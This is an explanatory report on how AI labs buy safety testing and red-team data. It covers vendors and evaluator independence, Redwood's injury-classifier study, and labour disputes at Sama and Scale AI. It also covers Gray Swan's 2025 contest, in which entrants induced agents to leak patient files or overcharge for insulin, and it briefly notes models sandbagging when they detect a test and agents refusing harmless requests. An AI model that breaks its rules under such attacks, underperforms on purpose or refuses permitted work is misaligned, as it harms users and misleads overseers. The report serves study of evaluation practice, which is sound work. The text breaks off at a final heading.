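# How AI labs outsource safety evaluation and red-team data

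## What labs buy, from whom, and what independence means

AI safety testing examines what harm an AI model could do and whether its safeguards hold. The labs that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do much of this testing themselves, but they also buy some from outside suppliers. These range from freelancers who write abusive prompts for an hourly fee to research organisations that examine a model before its release and publish a report on it. When a lab announces that outside experts tested its model, it may mean any of these suppliers, who differ greatly in what they get to see and what they are free to disclose.

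### Three purchases

Labs buy adversarial data, environments and outside judgements.

Adversarial data comes from red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, where part of a force played the enemy in war games. In AI, the product is mostly text: the prompts used to provoke bad answers, the surrounding conversation, and labels marking each answer as harmful or harmless. A lab can use this data to train a model to refuse such prompts, or hold it back as a test. In one early Anthropic project, several hundred untrained crowdworkers both provoked the chatbot and assessed its replies for harm.

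An environment is a simulated setting, such as a copy of a website or a computer network, in which a model acts and receives a score. Each task in it sets one objective, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) decides whether the model met it. Demand for environments grew as models changed. In May 2026 OpenAI said that older evaluations asked a model a question and judged the answer, whereas current models use tools and keep track of information over many steps. A tester needs a mock email account, not just a file of prompts, to see what a model does with access to someone's email. Labs use environments for training as well as testing, and vendors sell them for both.

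Labs get outside judgements from third-party evaluators, organisations that test a model or review a lab's claims about it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of work that often share the same label. In an independent evaluation, outsiders test a model with their own methods. In a methodology review, they read the lab's methods and results without repeating the tests. In expert probing, specialists such as biologists try the model on problems from their own field and report in a survey how much it helped. OpenAI treats red teaming as a separate category because its purpose is to stress particular safeguards.

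The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, adds a category it calls supplementation, in which outsiders design tests for the lab's internal use or help during busy periods. The Forum classes this work as third-party assessment, even though these outsiders extend the lab's own team rather than check it.

### From lab to freelancer

Adversarial data usually passes through four parties. The lab signs a contract with a vendor, a company that sells data, environments or testing services. The vendor relies on a staffing intermediary to recruit, assign and pay freelancers, who write and label the data as independent contractors.

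Surge AI, a vendor founded in 2020, is one example. Its clients have included OpenAI since 2021 and Anthropic since 2022, as well as Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors. Surge finds workers through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, which draws on more than a million people in 50 countries. In August 2026, Data Annotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work. Surge sells red teaming alongside preference labels and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring answers. Other supply chains are shorter, and an evaluator that judges a finished model often deals directly with the lab.

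Each party knows little about anyone it doesn't deal with directly. The lab knows the vendor and the data it receives, but may not know what the workers earn. Data Annotation's website does not mention Surge, so a freelancer may not know the vendor's name, let alone the lab's. Surge works under non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid the parties to reveal what they learn, and in 2023 it said its clients demanded the secrecy.

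The public has the least information about these arrangements. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3 and o4-mini, gives OpenAI zeros for disclosing its main sources of new human-made data, the instructions it gives them, and the workers' pay, location and protections. On pay and protections, OpenAI could have earned the point just by saying that it did not know.

Labs use outside people rather than hiring them partly to get breadth. For GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers who spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Few companies would keep such a group on staff between launches. The Frontier Model Forum likewise points to specialists in fields like biosecurity, whom a lab can call on without maintaining a large standing team for every risk. Contractors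 are also a variable cost, since a vendor can put more or fewer of them on a project and doesn't pay for benefits or idle months. Gillespie and colleagues note that this flexibility makes piecemeal work across a global workforce harder to trace and protect.

Labs also use outside testers for credibility. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, objected at a Stanford workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outsiders can answer that objection only if they have some independence from the lab. A lab that just wants more languages or cheaper labour doesn't need that independence.

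### A documented case: Redwood Research and Surge, 2022

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full public account of one such purchase, though it dates from several generations of models ago. The buyer was Redwood Research, an AI safety research group rather than a lab, but it bought the same kind of work that labs buy. Its system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which nobody got hurt. One model wrote candidate sentences. A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely each was to contain an injury, and the system threw out any that scored too high. Redwood paid contractors to write injuries that the classifier would let through.

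The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, mostly from fan fiction. Three rounds of attack followed. In the first, contractors typed a passage into a web page and watched the score change. They could submit the passage once it scored below 5% but still described an injury. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks. In the third, contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements. After each round, the team had people label the new examples and trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

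Redwood's contractors came mainly from Surge AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Surge says the best attackers combined creative writing with some understanding of machine learning and a lot of patience. They had to learn Redwood's definitions, including whether a zombie counts as a living person. Euphemisms and double negatives didn't work. Implying an injury worked better, as when a character must press a button in time to stop a crate from crushing her legs, and then the time runs out.

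To measure progress, the researchers timed contractors as they looked for a failure in the original classifier and in the final one.

| Classifier under attack | Average time without the tool | Average time with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (95% interval 16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Retraining about doubled the work of finding a failure. It made no visible difference on ordinary stories, where every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a test set of 100,033 snippets.

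Four months later Daniel Ziegler, the paper's first author, wrote as dmz in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that Redwood's first blog post about it had been too positive. A colleague using the same tool had taken about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies at once, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to spot the habits of these particular attackers.

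He did not blame the contractors. Redwood had told them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on the obvious ones. Pay can distort the data in a similar way. Surge AI's *How would a language model save Princess Peach?* points out that a bonus for each successful example encourages people to reuse simple tricks.

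A lab that outsources labelling can also lose track of how the work is done. Ziegler and colleagues could not state the workers' hourly wage on a checklist attached to their paper, because a third party handled the labelling. Through a miscommunication with the vendor, labellers of the main test set lost the option to answer "Unsure". The team then removed that option from the adversarial test set too, for consistency, so many borderline attacks were recorded simply as injuries. The volume of work is also unclear. Surge wrote of returning "tens of thousands of examples", while the paper's counts of human-written attacks total fewer than 10,000. Surge may also have been counting labels or discarded attempts.

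### Writing a test, running it, judging the result

Redwood's contractors wrote and labelled the test material, while its researchers ran the experiments and interpreted the results. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, draws the same distinction between developing, conducting and interpreting an evaluation. Different parties can do these tasks in almost any combination. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned them itself to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them, and outsiders reviewed the method. OpenAI's reason for this arrangement was that few organisations outside the big labs have the infrastructure for such an experiment.

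In other cases, one organisation does all of this work. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, builds evaluations, runs them on pre-release models and writes its own public reports. There are practical reasons for this. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that drawing out a model's full abilities can take repeated trials on that model, so the developer of a test may need as much access as the person who runs it. They also note that interpreting a score properly can require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. The drawback is that the people best placed to notice a flaw in the test are the ones who made it.

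A vendor can also evaluate its own customers' models. Surge sells data and environments to labs, and as of August 2026 it maintained eight public benchmarks that compare the labs' models. It has a few large customers, and Contrary Research warns that losing even one would cost it a disproportionate share of its revenue. That gives Surge a reason to avoid offending a customer, though it doesn't prove that any particular ranking is biased.

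### Five questions about independence

An evaluator may be independent of a lab in one respect and dependent on it in another. Five questions keep these apart:

1. Who chooses the evaluator?
2. Who pays?
3. What may the evaluator see?
4. What may it publish?
5. Can its finding change a release?

Labs have mostly been free to choose how they use outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, which leaves both decisions to the developer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs an institute for AI auditing, told Fortune in January 2026 that "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts" (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

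The effect of payment on independence is harder to judge. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some assessors decline payment. SecureBio accepts payment for some assessments and refuses it for others, and discloses which. Rules like these remove the most direct incentive to produce favorable results, but they don't address Thurnherr and colleagues' concern that an evaluator that depends on repeat business has reason to stay on good terms with its customers. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that labs pay into a common fund, since philanthropic funding has been too small and unpredictable to support the work.

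An evaluator's access limits what it can discover. OpenAI has given some assessors early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and the models' written reasoning. That reasoning can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose because it has detected the test. The Forum's general principle is to provide only the minimum information necessary. This protects trade secrets, but when the lab decides what is necessary, evaluators will struggle to find problems it has not anticipated.

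Contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require assessors to submit their work for review and written approval before publishing, which is stricter than the phrase "independent evaluation" suggests. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. One excerpt exempts results from publicly available versions, so OpenAI has the most control before a launch, when a warning would matter most. SecureBio, which has tested unreleased OpenAI models, states a narrower rule under which developers can point out confidential business information for removal but have no authority to cut unfavourable findings. It is unclear from the two documents which rule would prevail in a dispute.

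OpenAI's account shows assessors' effect on its tests more clearly than their effect on its releases. Reviewers of the gpt-oss work made recommendations, and OpenAI adopted some and gave its reasons for rejecting others. It also counted the experts' probing of GPT-5 as part of its overall assessment for deployment. Its account doesn't mention any assessor having the right to delay a launch.

An evaluator can be independent in some ways and not in others. Suppose a charitable foundation pays all the costs of a hypothetical evaluator called Larkfield. A lab invites Larkfield to test whether a new model can help with cyberattacks, and lets it publish whatever it finds. Larkfield is fully independent in its funding and its right to publish. But the lab chose Larkfield over two rivals with tougher tests, gave it only the version with every safeguard switched on, and scheduled the launch for the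 day before the report was due, so even a damning report would come out after the model was on sale. A consultant paid by the lab and bound by a strict NDA would lack Larkfield's independence, but might prevent more harm if they had full access to the model and the executive who approves launches listened to them.

### How much anyone outside can know

Answering the five questions for a real case usually requires reading the contract, and the contracts are secret. The excerpts that OpenAI selected and published are a rare exception. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes the practice as "often rendered opaque by non-disclosure agreements". Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research and drew on no internal company information, add that the little the public knows has come from the industry's own promotional material.

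Disclosure has not been improving. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on what they reveal about their models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69. The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers rewrote many of the criteria that year and assessed a different set of companies. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and only some of the companies let third parties test a model before release.

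The remaining evidence comes from leaks, lawsuits, incident reports and voluntary statements, each with its own slant. Surge's treatment of its workers came to public attention partly through a lawsuit alleging that it misclassified them as contractors. OpenAI described a faulty test set-up at Irregular, one of its outside cybersecurity testers, because models had reached the public internet through it. Lawsuits and incident reports cover failures, and labs tend to announce successes, so there is little public record of routine work.

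Much of this evidence also concerns training data in general. Surge reported revenue of $1.2 billion for 2024, but that figure covers everything it sold, and no public breakdown shows how much came from red teaming.

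## Workers paid to read and write harmful text: Sama and Scale AI's Outlier

In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, a data-labelling company based in San Francisco with an office in Nairobi, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. More is known about this contract than most, including what OpenAI paid Sama and what the workers earned. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME, drew on hundreds of pages of the two companies' internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four of the workers, who stayed anonymous to protect their livelihoods.

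Sama's workers read existing harmful text. A few years later, freelancers on Scale AI's Outlier platform were also writing harmful text, and some of them have sued.

### Labels for ChatGPT's filter

GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, wrote fluently but was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. OpenAI had trained it on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, which even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean by hand. OpenAI instead borrowed a method from social media companies such as Facebook. People labelled the kind of harm in each passage, and a classifier like Redwood's learned from their labels. OpenAI could use the classifier to catch toxic answers before they reached ChatGPT's users, and to remove harmful text from the training data for future models. OpenAI confirmed to TIME that Sama's work contributed to both uses.

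Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, ranging from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Around three dozen workers labelled them in three teams divided by subject. Junior labellers, called agents, did most of the reading, and quality analysts checked their work. Richard Mathenge, a Sama worker who later appeared in TIME under his own name, spent months classifying the passages.

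The right label was not always obvious. In March 2022 a worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if a character did not consent at first but later seemed to take part willingly. No reply appears in the document where she asked, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. Redwood's labellers had similar trouble with borderline injuries. A filter learns from its labellers' decisions, so if nobody answers such questions, it learns from guesses.

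### What $12.50 an hour bought

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 together, and agreed to pay it $12.50 for each hour of work. Sama paid its agents a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month, plus a monthly bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for accuracy and speed. After tax, an agent could expect between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, while an analyst could reach $2. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

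Sama said the $12.50 rate covered its infrastructure, staff benefits, and the project's analysts and team leaders, as well as these wages. It disputed much of the rest of the workers' account.

| Point in dispute | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had only group sessions on offer, and one said managers repeatedly refused individual ones | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, at any time |

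Sama declined to say which roles earned the top of its pay range. The dispute over workload matters at least as much. A worker who reads 250 passages a shift, as the workers reported, has just over two minutes for each, compared with nearly eight minutes at Sama's figure of 70. Most adults need about four minutes to read 1,000 words. If the workers' figure is right, they saw far more disturbing text than Sama acknowledged and had much less time to label it correctly.

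All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. The four were about a ninth of the people on the project, and workers who agree to talk to a journalist may not be typical. Their accounts are good evidence that the work hurt some people, but not of how many it hurt.

OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It said it had understood that workers could get individual counselling and refuse any task without penalty, and that their exposure to explicit content would be limited. The workers said they did not get individual counselling, and Perrigo does not report any check by OpenAI on conditions in Nairobi.

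### Why Sama ended the contract

Sama gave notice in February 2022 and delivered its last labels in March, eight months early. It gave the public and its own workers different reasons.

Sama told TIME the reason was a separate pilot project that had begun that month. OpenAI had asked Sama to collect sexual and violent images, for a purpose OpenAI did not specify. Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 for $787.50, or about 56 cents an image. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI mentioned illegal categories only after the work had started. Sama's East Africa team objected, and the company stopped the pilot, cancelled all its other work for OpenAI and dismissed the staff who had accepted the request without proper vetting. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted images of child abuse and had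 not opened the files, so it could not confirm what was in them.

Sama gave many of the workers a different explanation. On February 14, TIME published an investigation of Sama's content moderation for Facebook, in which employees watched videos of killings and abuse for as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days later, Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Four employees said their managers gave the article as the reason. At a meeting with human resources later that month, workers were told that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to disturbing material. All of these explanations could be true, since a company criticized for one contract involving disturbing content had good reason to drop another that had come to include illegal images.

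Not all the workers welcomed the decision. One recalled telling Sama that the job was how they provided for their families. Most moved to other projects and lost the $70 bonus, which had made up 29% of an agent's fixed pay. Some lost their jobs. OpenAI said the contracts ended up worth about $150,000.

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would leave content moderation entirely, giving up a $3.9 million contract with Facebook and cutting about 200 jobs in Nairobi. In November 2026 it announced that it was liquidating its assets and closing because litigation against it had caused financial difficulties.

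### From reading to writing: Outlier

Scale AI, founded in San Francisco in 2016, sells training data to companies that include Alphabet and Meta, and Meta has owned a large minority stake in it since 2025. Scale staffs its language-model work through its own platform, Outlier, though some workers came through an outside firm, HireArt. Scale treats the workers as independent contractors and calls them contributors, but many call themselves taskers.

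Six of them described their work in a lawsuit, *Schuster v. Scale AI*, which ClassAction.org's *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit* summarises. Some tasks involved answering questions about suicide, weapons or murder so that a model could learn how to respond, and others involved producing the dangerous requests. One plaintiff, from Texas, says Scale gave her a category of crime and told her to find an image that fitted it, then write a question about the image that someone intending harm might ask. She also had to mark other prompts and images as safe or unsafe. Another plaintiff describes answering messages from real people, some of whom wanted to end their lives. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises employers, says some plaintiffs describe hours-long conversations in which the AI kept asking follow-up questions about disturbing scenarios.

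These are one side's allegations, but such tasks would produce the adversarial data that labs buy. The main difference from the work at Sama is that workers have to make up the requests, and to write a convincing one they have to think for a while like the person who would send it.

The quality of this data depends partly on how much time the writers have. In December 2024, Steve McKinney, a former Scale worker in California, filed another suit, alleging that Scale did not allow enough time to develop safeguards, including draft answers to questions about self-harm and violence (Bloomberg Law, *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says*, 2024). If he is right, this also affects the lab, because a model trained on rushed answers may learn to respond badly to suicidal users.

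### The lawsuits

The Schuster plaintiffs sued on January 17, 2025, in federal court in the Northern District of California. They want to represent thousands of taskers who worked on violent, sexual and other traumatic subjects. They accuse Scale of negligence and of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law. They say that nobody warned them during hiring what the work would involve, that the companies ignored requests for the therapy they had advertised, and that some people who complained faced retaliation. They report harms including nightmares, insomnia, depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder.

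They also claim two less familiar kinds of injury. Moral injury is the lasting distress that can follow when someone acts against deeply held values. Institutional betrayal is the harm of being let down by an employer that should have prevented or dealt with a distressing situation. Moral injury seems to fit Outlier's writing tasks better than Sama's labelling, where the harm comes from reading. Someone who has to compose a plausible request to hurt a child may be troubled by having written it, even if nothing graphic ever appears on the screen. The court would still have to decide whether Scale owed its contractors protection from such harm and whether the work caused their symptoms.

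Scale's spokesman, Joe Osborne, said the company obeys the law and has safeguards, including access to wellness programmes and a way to opt out, according to Best of AI's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. He also criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers, Clarkson Law Firm, for earlier unsuccessful suits against technology companies. Glenn Danas of Clarkson replied that Scale had forced people to view violent content without giving them a safe workplace. As with Sama, the two sides mostly disagree about whether the stated protections worked in practice. No ruling on the psychological claims seems to have been reported by late 2026.

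McKinney's suit, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, is mainly about wages. He argued that Scale controlled its workers so closely that they were really employees. He said Scale used software to take periodic screenshots of their computers, docked their pay when a task ran over its time estimate, and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. Clarkson Law Firm, which also brought this case, says Scale required workers to train and learn each new project without pay.

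California presumes that a worker is an employee, with rights to a minimum wage, overtime and breaks, unless the company can prove all three parts of the ABC test. The worker must be free of the company's control (A), do work outside the company's usual business (B), and have an established business of his or her own in that line of work (C). King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* argues that the second part is particularly hard for Scale to prove, because labelling data is its whole business. The firm represents workers in such cases and is looking for clients, but its argument on this point looks strong.

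No court has decided the case. Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million, about 1.4% of its 2024 revenue, while denying liability, and the court has given the settlement preliminary approval ahead of a final hearing. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 10, 2020 and February 28, 2026. Workers in other states or countries get nothing from it. Because it resolves wage claims, it doesn't establish whether the content harmed anyone.

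Employee status would not have guaranteed good conditions either. Gazetteer SF reported that a full-time employee also sued Scale, saying she got no meal or rest breaks and that the company discouraged her from recording overtime. The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale in 2025.

In the newest dispute, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about Outlier in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria on October 27, 2026. Noyb challenges how much data Scale collects about its freelancers through screen monitoring and identity checks, and whether European law allows it, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Scale rejected the complaints the next day, saying that it discloses these practices and that contributors agree to them. No regulator has found wrongdoing.

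### Red teaming as a job

Lawsuits and interviews reveal individual cases of harm but are not designed to measure how common it is, and researchers have had little chance to measure it. Gillespie and colleagues argue that red teaming should be studied both as a way of testing software and as labour, including who does it and on what terms. They note that the term makes it easy to forget that a red team consists of people.

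Gillespie and colleagues mainly compare this work to content moderation. Both involve nearly the same subjects, including graphic violence, hate speech, sexual content, self-harm and child abuse. In both cases, technology companies seemed surprised by what their products showed people, started with their own staff, and then moved the work to outside vendors, often overseas. Social media companies kept moderators out of public view for years, and concern for their well-being came late. The researchers fear that AI companies will repeat this. Sama fits the comparison unusually well because it sold moderation to Facebook and labelling to OpenAI at the same time, and had workers in Nairobi do both.

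The comparison with content moderators works less well for Outlier. Moderators review what other people have posted and decide what to do about it, whereas red teamers try to create harmful material and may have to play an abuser over a long exchange. Evidence about trauma in moderators therefore applies fairly directly to labellers, but may not cover some of the effects on people who write attacks.

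Better employment terms don't remove every risk. Gillespie and colleagues observe that a lab's own red teamers usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse an assignment, and NDAs may stop them from raising concerns in public. Outside experts may find it easier to refuse, but are sometimes rewarded with free use of the model or a line on a CV instead of money. Gillespie and colleagues also warn about asking people from marginalised groups to test for abuse aimed at people like them. These testers may well spot problems that others overlook, but to do so they have to write or read hatred directed at themselves.

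All of this is well-informed argument, but Gillespie and colleagues did no empirical study for the essay. It is still unknown how many red teamers become ill and which tasks do the most damage.

### A union's survey of American data workers

Somewhat more is known about pay and conditions in the wider workforce. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, from the Communications Workers of America (CWA), presents a study by CWA's Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity. They surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 in depth. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mostly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

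The hourly rate overstates what many of them earned for their time. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone who worked the median week at the median wage and waited another eight hours unpaid would average about $11.76 an hour, including the wait.

Only 23% of respondents had health insurance through the job that might make them ill, though some of the rest may have had cover from elsewhere. Most (87%) said they were regularly given tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. This makes McKinney's complaint about rushed safety answers more believable, though the survey covered data work in general, not Scale's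 projects in particular.

The figures aren't reliable estimates for all American data workers. Even with a random sample of 160, the 23% would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. The larger problem is that people with grievances are more likely to hear about a union's survey and more willing to spend time on it. People who work on Google's products may also be overrepresented, because the Alphabet Workers Union organises them. And the respondents did various kinds of data work, including rating search results, so the survey doesn't separate those who handled violent or sexual material from those who never saw any. It does show that a good number of Americans do this work for low pay, without benefits and with hours of unpaid waiting. But 160 answers aren't enough to support CWA and TechEquity's broader conclusion that conditions in the United States resemble those in poorer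 countries.

Interviews elsewhere produced broadly similar findings. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, researchers contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and held over 50 in-depth interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Nearly all were training language models by writing prompts or judging answers, and some had to identify violent or otherwise sensitive responses. The interviews are useful for learning how the work is organised but, like the union's survey, are weak evidence of how typical the complaints are.

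### What higher pay changes

The industry could argue that Sama is no longer typical. By October 2026, AI companies' suppliers were offering specialists $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), and Data Annotation's advertised rates for general work started at $25. Both are many times what a labeller in Nairobi took home in 2022, even allowing for differences in living costs.

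These rates show that some people now earn far more, but they are mostly different people doing different work. The best-paid freelancers in Bianet's account are professionals such as lawyers, programmers and investment bankers, hired for their knowledge. The union's median of $15 suggests that low pay persists even in the United States. Pay may not have risen much for the people most exposed to harmful text, but none of the evidence here shows what labs' suppliers now pay for the most disturbing tasks.

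Even if pay had risen for everyone, the person in Texas would still have had to find the image and write the question. Pay compensates workers for exposure but doesn't reduce it, and can even increase it. Sama's $70 bonus gave a worker with a family to support a strong reason to stay on the teams that handled the worst material, and some workers objected when that material went away. Limiting daily volume or rotating workers to harmless tasks would reduce exposure directly, but would also make the data slower and more expensive to produce, which may explain why a bonus is the easier option.

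Workers can meaningfully consent to this work only if they know what it involves before they start and can later refuse a task without losing income. The Schuster plaintiffs say they did not know beforehand what they would have to read or write. Scale says its workers can opt out, but if opting out leaves a freelancer waiting unpaid for the next project, many will continue with tasks they would rather refuse. Higher pay could make refusing easier by letting workers build savings, but it could also make the job harder to turn down when it pays much better than the alternatives.

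A freelancer earning $50 an hour can afford a therapist more easily than one earning $15, but she still has to notice that she needs help, find someone, and explain her work to them while bound by an NDA. To help employers avoid lawsuits, Epstein Becker Green advises them to tell workers in advance what sort of data they will handle, let them opt out of disturbing content, provide mental health care that includes prevention and monitoring, and investigate complaints. None of this advice depends on how much the workers are paid.

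Job security may be the weakest part of this work, even for the well paid. Bianet describes highly qualified freelancers as easily replaced despite their rates, and a platform that can cut off a worker's access without notice can also discourage her from complaining. Clarkson Law Firm alleges that Scale's workers were more likely to lose their positions if they raised concerns. When workers can't safely raise concerns, the lab suffers too, because the people who write and label the data are often the first to notice that an instruction makes no sense or that a deadline is producing bad answers.

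## Attacks from prize contests and invited experts: Gray Swan and OpenAI's red-team network

Labs can also get adversarial data through prize contests and expert networks, without paying a workforce by the hour. In a prize contest, anyone may attack a set of models, and the organiser pays the people who succeed. In an expert network, a lab selects specialists in advance and calls on them under contract when it wants something tested. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, has run contests since 2024. OpenAI set up an expert network in 2023.

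### The 2025 agent contest

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, Gray Swan ran a contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which entrants attacked agents, or models that use tools to carry out a job. Each scenario gave an agent a role, simulated tools and a set of rules, and gave the entrant a goal that required the agent to break them. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the entrant had to obtain another patient's file. In another, the agent sold insulin, and the entrant had to get it to charge $350 a vial when the legal limit was $35.

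Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025). The models came from eight companies, and several were not yet public. Gray Swan hid the models' names and could disqualify anyone who tried to identify them.

The prize money came to $171,800. The UK institute and OpenAI sponsored the contest, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined as sponsors after it had started. AI judges scored each attempt immediately, and entrants who disagreed with a score could appeal to a human expert. The UK institute's staff calibrated the AI judges and heard appeals, and the US AI Safety Institute joined them on April 2, four days before the contest ended.

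The count of 62,000 therefore depends mostly on the AI judges' decisions. Zou and colleagues later applied a stricter AI judge before picking the best attacks for a benchmark, so some of the successes might not have passed a stricter test.

The rules page for Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* told entrants that their attacks would help the labs secure their models and the UK institute do its research. It did not specify whether labs that had not sponsored the contest would receive the attacks on their models. The researchers kept 4,700 attacks as a benchmark and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most of the agents broke their rules on nearly every goal within 10 to 100 tries per goal.

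### What a successful attack cost

Dividing the prize money by the paper's totals gives about 9.5 cents per attempt and $2.77 per successful attempt. These figures are very low for adversarial data, but they leave out most of the cost.

| Prize | Total | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards for total successes | $86,000 | The top 40 in each of the first two weekly rounds, the top 60 in the third, and the top 100 overall |
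| Shared pool | $45,000 | Everyone with a success, in proportion to their number |
| First to finish | $25,800 | $300 to the first person to achieve all of a round's goals on a given model |
| Needless refusals | $10,000 | $500 to each of the 20 people who found the most harmless requests that agents refused |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 to each of the first 50 new users to succeed |

Most entrants were paid nothing. The leaderboards had 240 paid places, and the last three prizes in the table could go to at most 156 people. Gray Swan paid out only when someone's winnings reached $100, so the shared pool alone could have qualified at most 450 others for payment. Even if nobody won twice, that adds up to 846 people, well under half of those who took part. A few more may have reached $100 with winnings carried over from earlier contests.

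Contest entrants did a lot of unpaid work. Nobody has published how long an attempt took, but at one minute each, the 1.8 million attempts would total 30,000 hours, and the prizes would average $5.73 an hour. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the union survey of American data workers, the same time would have cost $450,000. Unlike a buyer who pays by the hour, a contest organiser doesn't pay for attacks that fail, but still keeps a record of them.

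The prize total also excludes the cost of building 44 simulated workplaces, running the models and the AI judges, and paying staff at Gray Swan and two government institutes. Some entrants may have been competing for job interviews rather than cash, since Gray Swan and the UK institute offered to fast-track interviews for the ten entrants with the most successes.

### What paying for success does to the data

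Entrants could earn credit only once for each goal on each model, and speed broke ties. An entrant whose attack worked on one model therefore did best to try it immediately on the other models and then on the next goal. Zou and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical attacks that had worked on at least five goals and two models. These clusters are good evidence that different labs' models share weaknesses. But entrants had a financial reason to look for reusable attacks, so the data can't establish what share of an agent's possible failures these clusters represent.

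The list of goals also limited what people looked for, because entrants earned nothing for reporting dangerous agent behavior that was not on the list.

Contestants also have little incentive to look for rare failures. If an agent revealed a customer's data once in every 5,000 ordinary conversations, with no attacker involved, a company handling a million conversations a day would have 200 leaks a day. A contestant would need about 5,000 conversations on average to find one, while the average success in the 2025 contest took 29 attempts. Contestants have just as little reason to look for failures that build up slowly. If an agent gradually loses track of its instructions over a two-month project, a four-week contest with new goals every Saturday won't reveal it.

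OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, explicitly favors repeatable attacks. An attack that hijacks someone's agent qualifies only if it works at least half the time. This rule probably spares OpenAI's engineers many reports they could not reproduce, but it also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which would succeed about 1,000 times if a criminal tried it on 10,000 people's agents.

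Gray Swan offered a prize for needless refusals, which made up about 6% of the total prize money. Training a model only on successful attacks may make it turn down reasonable requests, and the refusals that entrants submitted help labs measure and correct this side effect.

### OpenAI's invited experts

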